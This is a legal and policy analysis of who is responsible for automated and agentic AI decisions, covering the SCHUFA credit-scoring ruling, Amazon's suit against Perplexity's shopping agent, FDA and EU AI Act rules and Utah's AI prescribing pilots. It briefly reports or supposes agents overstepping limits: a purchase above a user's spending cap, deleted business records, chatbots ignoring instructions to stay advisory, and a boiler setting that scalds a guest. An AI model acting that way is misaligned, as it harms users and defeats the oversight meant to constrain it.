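SCHUFA estimates the probability that people will repay their debts. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and bases the score on how that group has behaved. A lender turned down a loan applicant, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had arrived at the score.

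SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method in general terms, but refused to list the factors or their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection authority rejected OQ's complaint. OQ then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU Court of Justice how to interpret the law.

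Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. If only the bank decided, SCHUFA had made no decision, and the bank could say that its own decision was not solely automated as long as an employee had looked at the file.

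The Court of Justice ruled on case C-634/21 on 7 December 2023. It read the word "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. Whether the score significantly affected OQ depended on what banks did with it, and the Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice therefore held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract with the person.

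The court reasoned that if it treated the score as mere preparation for the bank's decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ the safeguards in Article 22 or the related right to information about the logic behind an automated decision. The bank might owe that information but generally couldn't supply it, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The court called this a "lacuna in legal protection" and saw a risk that companies would use it to get around the law.

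The court did not find that SCHUFA had broken the law. Article 22 allows automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. The judges in Wiesbaden had doubted that a German statute on scoring was a valid authorisation, and the court left that question to them. OQ had asked for information and corrections, so the judges weren't deciding whether SCHUFA should compensate anyone for a lost loan.

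In a later judgment, from February 2025, the Court of Justice considered the case of a customer whom an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that such a customer is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. If the scorer claims trade secrets, it must show them to the authority or court, which weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the scorer's interest in secrecy.

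"Draws strongly" has no numerical threshold and can be hard to measure. Suppose a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores. Its employees may be following the score without thinking, or they may be reading each file and usually agreeing with the score. To find out, the bank could give the same files to employees who can't see the score. If they refused only 60, the score would account for 38 of the refusals. If they refused 97, the score would have little effect. The Court of Justice did not ask for this kind of evidence. It relied on the finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, which shows more clearly that banks agree with the score than that the score influences them.

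After the judgment, SCHUFA publicly disputed that finding, saying that most of its customers considered its scores important but not usually decisive on their own. A scorer's obligations now depend on how its customers behave, which it may not be able to observe. The scorer could add a contract clause requiring banks not to rely too heavily on the score. The clause would be accurate if the banks followed it. If they still refused nearly everyone with a low score, it would understate the system's autonomy, just as a clause requiring a user to review actions does when she has no time to review them.

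### Perplexity and the shopper's permission

Comet, Perplexity's web browser, has an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user tells it to find a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page in her browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Before the launch, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in the store. Amazon later tried technical blocks and a formal letter, then sued in November 2025.

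According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the dispute centered on Perplexity's decision not to send Amazon a signal that an agent was active. Amazon could have used the signal to block the agent. Without it, the agent looked like an ordinary shopper, so Amazon could not tell how much of the shopping a person was doing.

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking that also allows civil suits, and on a similar California statute. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's computers "without authorization". Perplexity argued that the user gave the instructions and the permission, and that Perplexity's computers never accessed Amazon's.

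In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court that is also hearing Mobley's case, ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of Amazon accounts while the lawsuit continued. Courthouse News quotes her finding that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon". The law firm Jones Day (2026) explains that the precedent is a 2016 case about Power Ventures, a company that used Facebook members' logins with their consent. In that case the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform can revoke such access even if its users have agreed to it.

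The Ninth Circuit suspended Chesney's order within days and overturned it on 4 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the court first considered who had communicated with Amazon. It reasoned that the user's browser fetched the pages, the Assistant analysed what the browser displayed, and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The judges then asked whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon by using the Assistant as a tool, and concluded that the user had accessed it with the Assistant's help. They wrote that "[h]owever advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool", and that it could not itself be the one gaining access because the statute punishes "whoever" does so, which they read to mean a person.

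Stockopedia reports that at the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving a key to Perplexity, which then enters Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at the checkout. Amazon answered that Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026).

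The Safari comparison understates what the Assistant does. Autofill types an address the shopper has already chosen, while the Assistant works out how to get to a product. The judges didn't settle which comparison was right because they needed to decide only who had entered Amazon's computers, and an agent that chooses every click could still be acting through the user's browser.

The judges had two further reasons to lean towards Perplexity. The hacking law carries criminal penalties, and courts resolve real ambiguity in such laws in favour of the accused. The judges also feared that if Perplexity's access was illegal, its users might be committing a crime by helping. When they considered whether Amazon needed urgent protection, they found its evidence of harm weak. SCC Online reports that the judges thought customers would blame the Assistant for a worse shopping experience, because they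 had chosen to use it.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider. On 10 September the court refused to disturb the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Later that month Amazon returned to the lower court, alleging that Perplexity's own servers contradicted something the company had told the appeals judges (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). If Amazon can prove that, and if the false statement was about whether those servers contact Amazon's, the August ruling loses its main factual basis. As of early December 2026, the agent may use the store and the lawsuit continues.

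### Whether "the user did it" also makes the user pay

To get access to Amazon's store, Perplexity described its agent as an extension of the user. The judges limited their ruling to access and expressly left open whether "in other contexts, including tort claims, Perplexity can avoid liability" for what the agent does. Perplexity could therefore keep its access to Amazon and still have to pay a customer its agent harms.

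The ruling may nevertheless affect users. In a footnote, the judges wrote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, asks where this leaves them. If it is the shopper who accesses the site, she also breaks a term that bans agents. She probably isn't a hacker, because she is using her own account, but Amazon could close it. Perplexity would know about the ban, but she might not.

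The judges' reading of "whoever" could matter for purchases too. Suppose the subscriber from the earlier example, whose agent bought a $2,000 laptop despite her $800 limit, had used Comet. Her bank could cite the Ninth Circuit to argue that she bought the laptop herself with a faulty tool. That would stretch the ruling, which interprets a different statute and concerns a user who wanted the Assistant to shop on Amazon. She could reply that exceeding the limit was not her act, even though entering the store was.

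Software companies can also change how their products work to fit the ruling. Wilson Sonsini advises makers of agents to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the websites their agents visit. A company could do this by moving the browser onto the user's laptop. The user would have no more control over the agent than before, but the law would more clearly treat her as the person acting, even if she was asleep at the time.

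OpenAI's dots show the limits of the ruling because each has its own cloud computer. If a dot visits a shop from there, OpenAI's machines communicate with the shop's, which doesn't fit the judges' description of Comet. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the judges also declined to say whether a developer with more control over its agent could be the one gaining access.

Goldman doubts that it will be easy to draw the line between a software provider's actions and its users' actions. He recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG. As he reads the murky facts, RMG supplied ticket brokers with software for grabbing scarce tickets and helped them disguise their requests. On the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, perhaps Ticketmaster should have pursued only the brokers. Or perhaps a provider that helps its users enough becomes the one acting, though no court has said how much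 help is enough.

### Influence, function and permission

| | Workday | SCHUFA | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the court looked at | The function that employers had delegated | The score's actual influence on banks | Who entered Amazon's computers, which made the user's permission enough |
| How it read the law | Broadly, to protect job applicants | Broadly, to protect people whom automated decisions affect | Narrowly, because the law is also a criminal one |
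| Who would answer if the company did not | Possibly nobody | A bank that can't explain the score | The user, under Amazon's terms |
| Where the case stood in December 2026 | Before trial | Question of EU law answered; the outcome left to the German court | Injunction overturned; lawsuit continuing |

Much of the difference between the outcomes comes from the second row. Lin cited the principle that courts should read anti-discrimination statutes generously, and the Ninth Circuit cited the principle that they should read criminal statutes cautiously. Neither principle applies to an ordinary injury claim, so neither the developer nor the injured person can assume that a judge would agree with them about whether the agent was the user's tool.

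Suppose the hotel's agent logs in to a recruitment website with the manager's password, screens 200 applicants for a porter's job and passes him the ten best. If the agent worked through his browser, as Comet does, the Ninth Circuit would treat the manager as the one who entered the website. If the screening disproportionately rejected older applicants, Lin's reasoning could make the developer liable alongside the hotel. In Europe, if the manager never looked beyond the ten, the other 190 could argue that the agent had made an automated decision about them. The developer could therefore count as a toolmaker under computer-access law but as a decision-maker under discrimination and data protection law.

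None of these laws would help the guest the same agent scalded. Changing a boiler's temperature is not a hiring function or a decision based on her personal data, and no one doubts that the agent had permission to use the controls. Her claim would rest on negligence or a defective product, and neither would require her to show that the developer had decided anything.

A court could still use the method from the SCHUFA case and ask what the human did in practice. If the developer argued that the night manager was supervising, the guest's lawyer could ask for the log of earlier boiler changes and count how many he had reversed. If he had reversed none of 500, that alone wouldn't settle the question, because the agent might have been right every time. But if, according to the log, he had also opened only three of the 500 reports, it would be hard to argue that he had been deciding anything.

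## Medical software and EU rules that classify by intended purpose

Unlike courts, which judge software after something has gone wrong, regulators often have to decide which duties a maker owes before its product goes on sale. Many laws base that decision on the product's intended purpose, meaning the use its maker states for it. In the United States, intended purpose helps separate medical devices from software that only advises clinicians. In the European Union, it helps determine which AI systems are "high-risk". A modest description can spare a maker expensive duties in both places, though both sets of rules include some check on whether the description is true.

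### The US exemption for software that advises clinicians

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device, and many devices need its permission before they go on sale. In 2016 Congress took some software that advises clinicians out of the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists four conditions, and the software has to meet all of them:

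1. It doesn't process medical images, or signals from laboratory instruments and sensors.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's test results or published treatment guidelines.
3. It makes recommendations to a health professional and doesn't replace or direct that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that she relies mainly on her own judgment.

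The statute defines these conditions by what the software is "intended" to do, so it seems a maker could meet them by stating the right intention. But the FDA has made the fourth condition something an outsider can check, by recommending that the maker identify the inputs, describe in plain language how it developed and tested the algorithm, and tell the clinician what is missing from the patient's record.

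One of the FDA's examples is a program that reads a patient's medical record and lists follow-up options for a doctor after a mammogram. The doctor makes the choice and has time to consider it, but the FDA would still regulate the program as a device because she can't see which inputs it used, whether its training data resembled her patients, or which variables affected the result. Without that information, calling her the decision-maker would understate what the software does.

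Software for urgent decisions also fails the fourth condition, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to check the advice. The FDA cites automation bias, people's tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, and notes that it gets worse under time pressure. A maker therefore can't rely on a clinician's supervision when the clinician has no time to supervise, a limit that most of the contract terms for AI agents lack.

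The fourth condition requires only an opportunity to review the advice, so the software would still be exempt if a doctor received a perfect explanation and accepted the advice without reading the explanation. In the SCHUFA case, by contrast, the EU Court of Justice relied on what banks did with the scores.

Exemption from device law helps the maker's defence if a patient is harmed, though it doesn't settle who pays. The maker sold its product on the understanding that the clinician decides for herself, so it can argue that a bad decision was hers. That argument is fair when she really could check the advice.

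### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA issued its revised guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with another version on 29 January. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the revision as a way to cut unnecessary regulation. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds that the revision changed less than his description suggests.

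The main change is in how the FDA treats software that gives a single answer. Under the 2022 guidance, such software failed the third condition, so makers had to offer a list of options even where only one made medical sense. The FDA still reads the statute that way, but it no longer intends to enforce device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It doesn't explain how a maker should decide that only one option is appropriate. A doctor can more easily approve a single answer without thinking, so the new policy depends more on her ability to review it.

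The rule on urgent decisions moved from the third condition to the fourth, with little practical effect. For example, the FDA won't enforce device rules against software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack from blood tests and smoking history, but it will regulate the same program if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

Covington also points out that the FDA guidance has no new policy on health chatbots for patients and doesn't explain how products built on generative AI could meet the exemption's conditions. Software that advises patients directly can't use the exemption, although the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules against some low-risk products. The guidance isn't binding on companies or courts.

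### Chatbots instructed to stay within the exemption

The developer of a general chatbot can avoid these questions by stating that its product is not for medical use. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested how much such limits restrict what a chatbot does. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 the FDA's criteria and instructed them to give only advice that the exemption allows. Then they asked about preventive care and medical emergencies.

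Both models stayed within the criteria on preventive care. In emergencies, GPT-4 gave device-like advice, such as a specific diagnosis or treatment, in 100% of its responses, and Llama-3 in 52%. In another test, where a "desperate intern" asked for help with a patient, 36% to 80% of responses were device-like, depending on the model and how much guidance the prompt contained.

The study had few scenarios, and both models are now well out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. The advice wasn't bad, and some of it was what a bystander should do, such as giving naloxone for an opioid overdose. A chatbot that refused to mention naloxone would be worse. The study matters here because an instruction to act only as an adviser did not reliably limit the software's output, just as written instructions failed to restrain the agents in the PocketOS and Davos cases.

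Whether a chatbot is legally a medical device depends on its intended use, so device-like output alone doesn't make it one. *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, from the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute (Penn LDI), observes that clinicians increasingly use chatbots for decisions and that these tools would probably count as devices if companies marketed them for that purpose. Under FDA regulations, a company's advertising and conduct can reveal an intended use that its label denies. But since 2021 those regulations have stated that a company's knowledge that clinicians use its product in some other way is not enough by itself to establish an intended use.

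Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for health questions, is already a medical device because its intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms and it has no real safeguards against people using it that way. OpenAI said at launch that the service is not for diagnosis or treatment. That statement would carry less weight if the FDA judged intended use by how a product behaves and how people predictably use it, but it could keep a very capable system outside device law if the FDA judged mainly by what the company promotes.

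### A maker that accepted an autonomous role

Some makers have chosen to be responsible for the decision. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. Its result is a recommendation either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to test again in a year, and no clinician has to interpret the image. In the 900-patient trial that the FDA relied on, it correctly identified 87.4% of those with the disease and 89.5% of those without it. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for the system's diagnosis when clinics use it as directed.

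This software analyses images, so it could not have used the exemption for advice. A supervision label would also have made no sense, because the product is meant to bring the test to family doctors, most of whom can't read a retinal photograph well enough to supervise the result. The maker could afford to accept responsibility partly because the task is narrow, like that of Mercedes's traffic-jam system, and because the trial had measured the error rate.

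### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah lets companies test AI under temporary exemptions from state law. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes Doctronic's system as "autonomous AI" that may legally take part in medical decisions. Bressman's *U.S. AI Boom Could Cause Health Care Costs to Soar* (2026) notes that Doctronic markets itself as an AI doctor. The system renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). It can't prescribe a new drug or change a dose.

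In autumn 2026 a second company, Nolla Health, began a pilot in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne creams. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the pilot's stages. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the stages for Doctronic. Both sides signed that agreement in October 2025, although it is titled a draft.

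| Stage | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla: first prescriptions for acne |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A doctor reviews each one before it goes to the pharmacy, for the first 250 patients | A doctor approves each one before it is issued, for 100 patients |
| 2 | A doctor reviews each one afterwards, for the next 1,000 patients | A doctor reviews prescriptions afterwards, every day, for 500 patients |
| 3 | Doctors review 5–10% each month | Doctors review a sample each week |

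Doctronic's founders gave Fortune a stricter version of the first stage, with 250 reviewed renewals for each category of medication.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state, signed a letter recommending that the state immediately suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state refused the next day. Officials answered in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) asked for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

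The state had called the system autonomous when announcing it, but pointed to human review when defending it. Both descriptions were accurate because the pilot was in its first stage and aimed to reach the third. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle made both points in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, saying that doctors were in the loop but "the AI is still doing all the work".

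In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They disagreed with the rest, so they were evidently reading the recommendations, unlike a night manager who never reverses a boiler change.

At the same rates, 1,000 requests in the second stage would produce 720 recommended renewals, and about 65 of those would go to a pharmacy before a doctor disagreed. Most might do no harm. About three months into the pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, Doctronic had rated none of its disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk", and nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state. But the sample was small, and the company's own doctors did the reviewing.

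Doctronic has also publicised a 99.2% match with human clinicians. That figure comes from its own study of 500 urgent-care visits and measures agreement on treatment plans, not accuracy on renewals.

### Who is insured, and who can be sued

A patient harmed by a prescription normally seeks redress from the doctor who signed it. Under a clause in its agreement with Doctronic, Utah won't enforce its licensing and professional-conduct rules against a provider who is only the "named prescriber" on a renewal and has no direct contact with the patient. Without that clause, a doctor could lose a licence over a decision that software made, much as the operators Elish describes took the blame for machines they barely controlled. The clause covers only enforcement by the state, so a patient could still sue the doctor.

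Patients also keep every "legally available remedy" against Doctronic. The company says it has a malpractice policy covering the AI, and it told Fortune that the policy holds the system to the same legal standard as a doctor. The agreement requires the company to have adequate financial resources but doesn't mention insurance. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, noted that Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for harm caused by its products. A malpractice policy generally pays what the insured company legally owes, so if the disclaimer were valid, the policy might have nothing to pay. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Mello added that courts haven't settled whether the company has a doctor's responsibility,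 mostly because no one has brought the question to them.

The Utah Department of Commerce's agreement with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars the company from limiting its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from its AI's outputs in any terms it puts to users. Nolla also had to submit those terms to the state before it started. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google cap their liability in the terms described earlier. Utah could forbid a cap because Nolla needed the state's permission, and a company that didn't need it would have no reason to agree.

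A state can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in the ASCO article whether Nolla's system is a medical device and, if so, whether it had the FDA's permission. The system chooses treatments for patients partly from photographs of their faces. Under the FDA's January guidance, it would fail the first condition for exemption, because it analyses an image for a medical purpose, and the third, because it isn't advising a health professional. The company could still argue that some other FDA policy applies. The physicians' reviews wouldn't by themselves qualify the system for the exemption, particularly once it issues prescriptions before anyone reviews them.

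### Intended purpose in the EU's AI Act

European rules for medical software are stricter than those in the United States. *New regulatory thinking is needed for AI-based personalised drug and cell therapies* explains that software recommending treatments to clinicians counts in the EU as a device of at least moderate risk, even where US rules would exempt it. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, extends classification by purpose to many other fields.

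The Act defines intended purpose as the use intended by the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The evidence includes the instructions, technical documentation, promotional material, and sales statements. A provider that calls its system an "assistant" in its legal terms but advertises it as an independent worker therefore can't expect authorities to read only the terms. If the provider uses modest language everywhere, the definition gives authorities less basis for finding a broader purpose.

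A system is high-risk if its purpose is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. The provider of such a system has to manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, keep records and design it so that people can oversee it. Under Article 6(3), a system on the list escapes these duties if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights, including by not materially influencing a decision. The exemption covers systems that the provider intends for one of four kinds of task:

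- **A narrow procedural task**, such as detecting duplicate applications.
- **Improving finished human work**, such as polishing the language of a document.
- **Detecting patterns in past decisions**, such as checking whether a teacher's grades departed from her usual pattern, without replacing her assessment.
- **Preparing for an assessment**, such as translating or indexing documents that a person will then read.

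A listed system is always high-risk if it "performs" profiling of people, even if the provider intends it only for one of these four tasks. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. An authority can test for it by looking at what the software does with the data, whatever the provider intended.

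A provider that relies on the exemption has to document its assessment before it sells the system and show that documentation to the authorities on request. As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires the provider to register the system in an EU database. National authorities can reclassify the system, order corrections, and fine the provider if they find that it misclassified the system to get around the rules. Under the UK self-driving test a minister decides, but under the Act the provider decides first, and officials may never review its decision. The written assessment does leave a dated record of the provider's reasons, which was missing in the dispute over Tesla's classification.

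### A shortlist described as preparation

Suppose the hotel's agent in the earlier example scores the CVs of the 200 applicants for the porter's job on how well each applicant is likely to do, then picks the ten best. The developer describes this as "preparing" a shortlist and stresses that the manager makes every hiring decision.

The Act lists analysing job applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk uses, so the system is high-risk unless an exemption applies. The developer would cite the exemption for tasks that prepare for an assessment. The first difficulty is that the agent's ranking determines which applicants the manager reads about, so it materially influences the outcome. The developer could try to fix this by having the manager read all 200 CVs with the scores beside them.

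The second difficulty would remain. Using someone's personal data to score how well she is likely to perform at work is profiling, so the exemption does not apply, however carefully the manager reads and whatever the developer calls the product.

| What the agent does with the 200 CVs | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Removes duplicates and puts every CV in the same format | Exempt as a narrow procedural task |
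| Translates CVs, and the manager reads them all | Exempt as preparation |
| Removes applicants who lack a legally required licence | Arguable: it checks a fact rather than evaluating a person, but it also decides who is excluded |
| Scores applicants and passes on the best ten | High-risk, because it profiles them |
| Scores applicants, and the manager reads every CV | High-risk, because it profiles them |

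The third row resembles the spreadsheet that Judge Lin distinguished from Workday's tools, since the agent only applies the employer's rule and makes no judgment of its own. The last row shows a drawback of the profiling exception. A hotel's diligent supervision does not change the agent's classification, and the developer has less reason to build in real review. The high-risk duties partly offset this by requiring human oversight.

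### When the deployer changes the purpose

A company that buys an ordinary system and uses it for a high-risk purpose takes over the provider's duties. If the hotel buys a general office assistant whose developer has ruled out use in recruitment, and uses it to rank applicants, the hotel becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original developer normally has to supply information and technical help, unless it clearly specified that its system must not be made high-risk.

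That is fair when a customer knowingly ignores an exclusion, because the developer can't prepare for every use and the hotel knows what it is doing with the CVs. But a developer can exclude recruitment in one sentence without removing the agent's ability to rank applicants, and a small hotel could hardly carry out the risk management and technical documentation that the Act expects of a provider. If the developer's advertisements show the agent sorting job applications, they contradict the exclusion, and the hotel could argue that recruitment was an intended purpose.

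Agents raise a harder question because they choose their own steps. The manager might forward 200 emails and write "help me find a porter", and the agent might decide on its own to score the applicants. Legislators wrote the rule for an organisation that decides to change a system's purpose, and it is unclear whether the manager has made such a decision. A developer that wanted its exclusion to have a practical effect could make the agent refuse to rank job applicants.

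None of these high-risk duties applies yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for listed uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed those for AI that forms part of regulated products, such as lifts and toys, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Until the hiring duties apply, rejected applicants depend mainly on discrimination law and on data protection law, including the right at issue in the SCHUFA case.

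### The new Product Liability Directive

The AI Act creates duties toward the public but no general right to compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, also adopted in 2024, covers compensation for injury. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states had to adopt it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software, so lawyers argued about whether software was a product.

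The new directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or on the maker's servers. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, an exclusion that might cover a hobbyist's programs but not a company's paid agent. A maker also remains responsible for defects caused by its updates, or by its failure to provide security updates, as long as it controls the software.

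An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider its presentation, including labels and instructions, so a label calling for human supervision still counts. They also consider reasonably foreseeable use, which, according to the directive's preamble, includes misuse that isn't unreasonable, such as a machine's user losing concentration. According to the preamble, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

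For the guest scalded by the hotel's boiler, this removes the risk that a court will decide that software is not a product. If the developer shows that it sold "an assistant you supervise", she can answer that a hotel would foreseeably let it run overnight, and that an agent able to heat the water to a dangerous temperature without asking was not as safe as she was entitled to expect. If the developer refused to disclose relevant evidence after a court ordered it to, the court would presume that the agent was defective, a rule that would have mattered in a dispute like the one over Tesla's crash data.

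The directive also changes how much a supervisor's mistake reduces the maker's liability. If a defect and a third party's conduct together cause an injury, the maker still owes the injured person full compensation, although it may then seek a contribution from the third party. In Benavides, Tesla owed only its 33% share of the compensatory damages. Under the directive, a maker in Tesla's position would owe the two victims' side the whole $129 million and would have to recover the driver's part itself. The directive has no equivalent of the punitive damages. Whenever a developer can't recover from the user, the full-compensation rule could raise its share above the 80% at which the $20 safeguard in the earlier example became worth adding.

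A maker can't limit or exclude this liability by contract with the injured person, so the caps and disclaimers in agents' terms would not work against a user injured by a defective agent. A developer could still try to make the hotel reimburse it under an indemnity, because the rule covers only contracts with the injured person.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property other than the defective product, and loss of data. It excludes property that the owner uses only for professional purposes, and data that the owner uses professionally, even if they also use it privately. It also excludes purely financial loss and discrimination. It would therefore not compensate the subscriber with the $2,000 laptop, PocketOS for its deleted business records, or an applicant whom the hotel's agent wrongly ranked 190th. They would have to rely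 on contract, national negligence law or discrimination law, where a developer's description of its agent can still matter a great deal.

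## Proposals to classify AI agents by what they can do

The company that sells an AI system writes its stated purpose, supervision label and contract terms, and it benefits if courts and regulators accept a description that understates the system's autonomy. Classifying agents by capability, meaning what they can do without a person's help, would reduce that advantage. California's definition of an autonomous vehicle already refers to capability. The most detailed proposals for AI agents, though, rank them by autonomy, which depends on how someone has set up the agent.

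### Levels based on the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents by the role their design leaves to the user. The paper's example is a user who wants to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy. One agent, with the same model and tools, handles this request at five levels of autonomy.

| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request |
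|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports while the user plans and does the research |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares out the tasks with the user, who can edit its work or take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the research, asking for the user's views along the way |
| 4 | Approver | Contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants sign-off on an important step |
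| 5 | Observer | Does everything; the user can read a log and press an emergency stop |

On this account, the developer chooses the agent's level of autonomy, which can differ from its capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it has to consult the user before each action, while a weak one can run alone on a simple task.

The middle levels are hard to tell apart. A level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the final report, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) tested a survey based on these roles. Participants found the options slow and difficult to interpret, so the researchers switched to a simple scale from close supervision to independent work. Experts can also disagree about how autonomous an agent is. Feng and colleagues put OpenAI's early agent Operator at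 level 2, where the user is a close collaborator, while Kolt's law article *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses Operator to introduce agents as "autopilots" that act with limited human involvement.

Carmakers assign their own levels on the SAE scale. To stop AI developers from doing the same, Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates". The developer would give an outside body a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent acts at a certain level and no higher. The outside body, perhaps a government institute or a nonprofit, would run private tests and certify a maximum level for that combination of model, instructions, tools and environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate if any of these changed.

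An agent's maximum autonomy is harder to classify when users can change its settings. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes software for scientific computing whose agents have three settings. At "assist" they only propose changes, at "approve" (the default) they act but need confirmation for riskier steps, and at "autopilot" they act without confirmation. Certifying the product at its highest setting would put it near level 5, even if most scientists never leave the default. Certifying it at the default would let a developer sell it as a level 4 product even though users could switch it to level 5.

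### A scale that moves liability to developers

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), by the think tank Interface, proposes a five-level scale to help courts decide who is liable. An agent's level depends on how broad its tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and which outside tools and systems it can reach, so the scale mixes capability with autonomy. Users would bear most of the liability at the lowest level, where they make the decisions, and developers would bear more of it at the top. Interface also suggests that strict liability might suit level 5, and level 4 too if built-in checks, such as sign-off for purchases, do not reduce the risk enough.

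The brief is inconsistent about the level at which responsibility starts to shift from users to developers. In its summary, the shift begins at levels 3 and 4, but in the main text users remain in charge up to level 3 and the shift comes at levels 4 and 5. This leaves responsibility unclear at level 3, where many products may fall. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which uses the scale by Feng and colleagues, places chat assistants at levels 1 to 3 and some business agents, including products from Google and Microsoft, at levels 3 to 5 once a company has set them running.

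Interface models its proposal on British law for self-driving cars. The 2024 Act sets a single threshold, and a minister decides which cars meet it, although Interface describes the law as using levels of autonomy. Interface acknowledges that AI agents have no such authorisation scheme. A court would therefore have to work out an agent's level of autonomy after the harm, and the developer's own description would be among the first evidence it considered.

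Interface also warns of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost. If users with little control over an agent bore no responsibility for it, they might choose the most autonomous one and stop worrying about it. Interface therefore wants users to remain responsible for choosing and deploying an agent carefully, even at level 5.

### Testing agents, reading their code and watching their use

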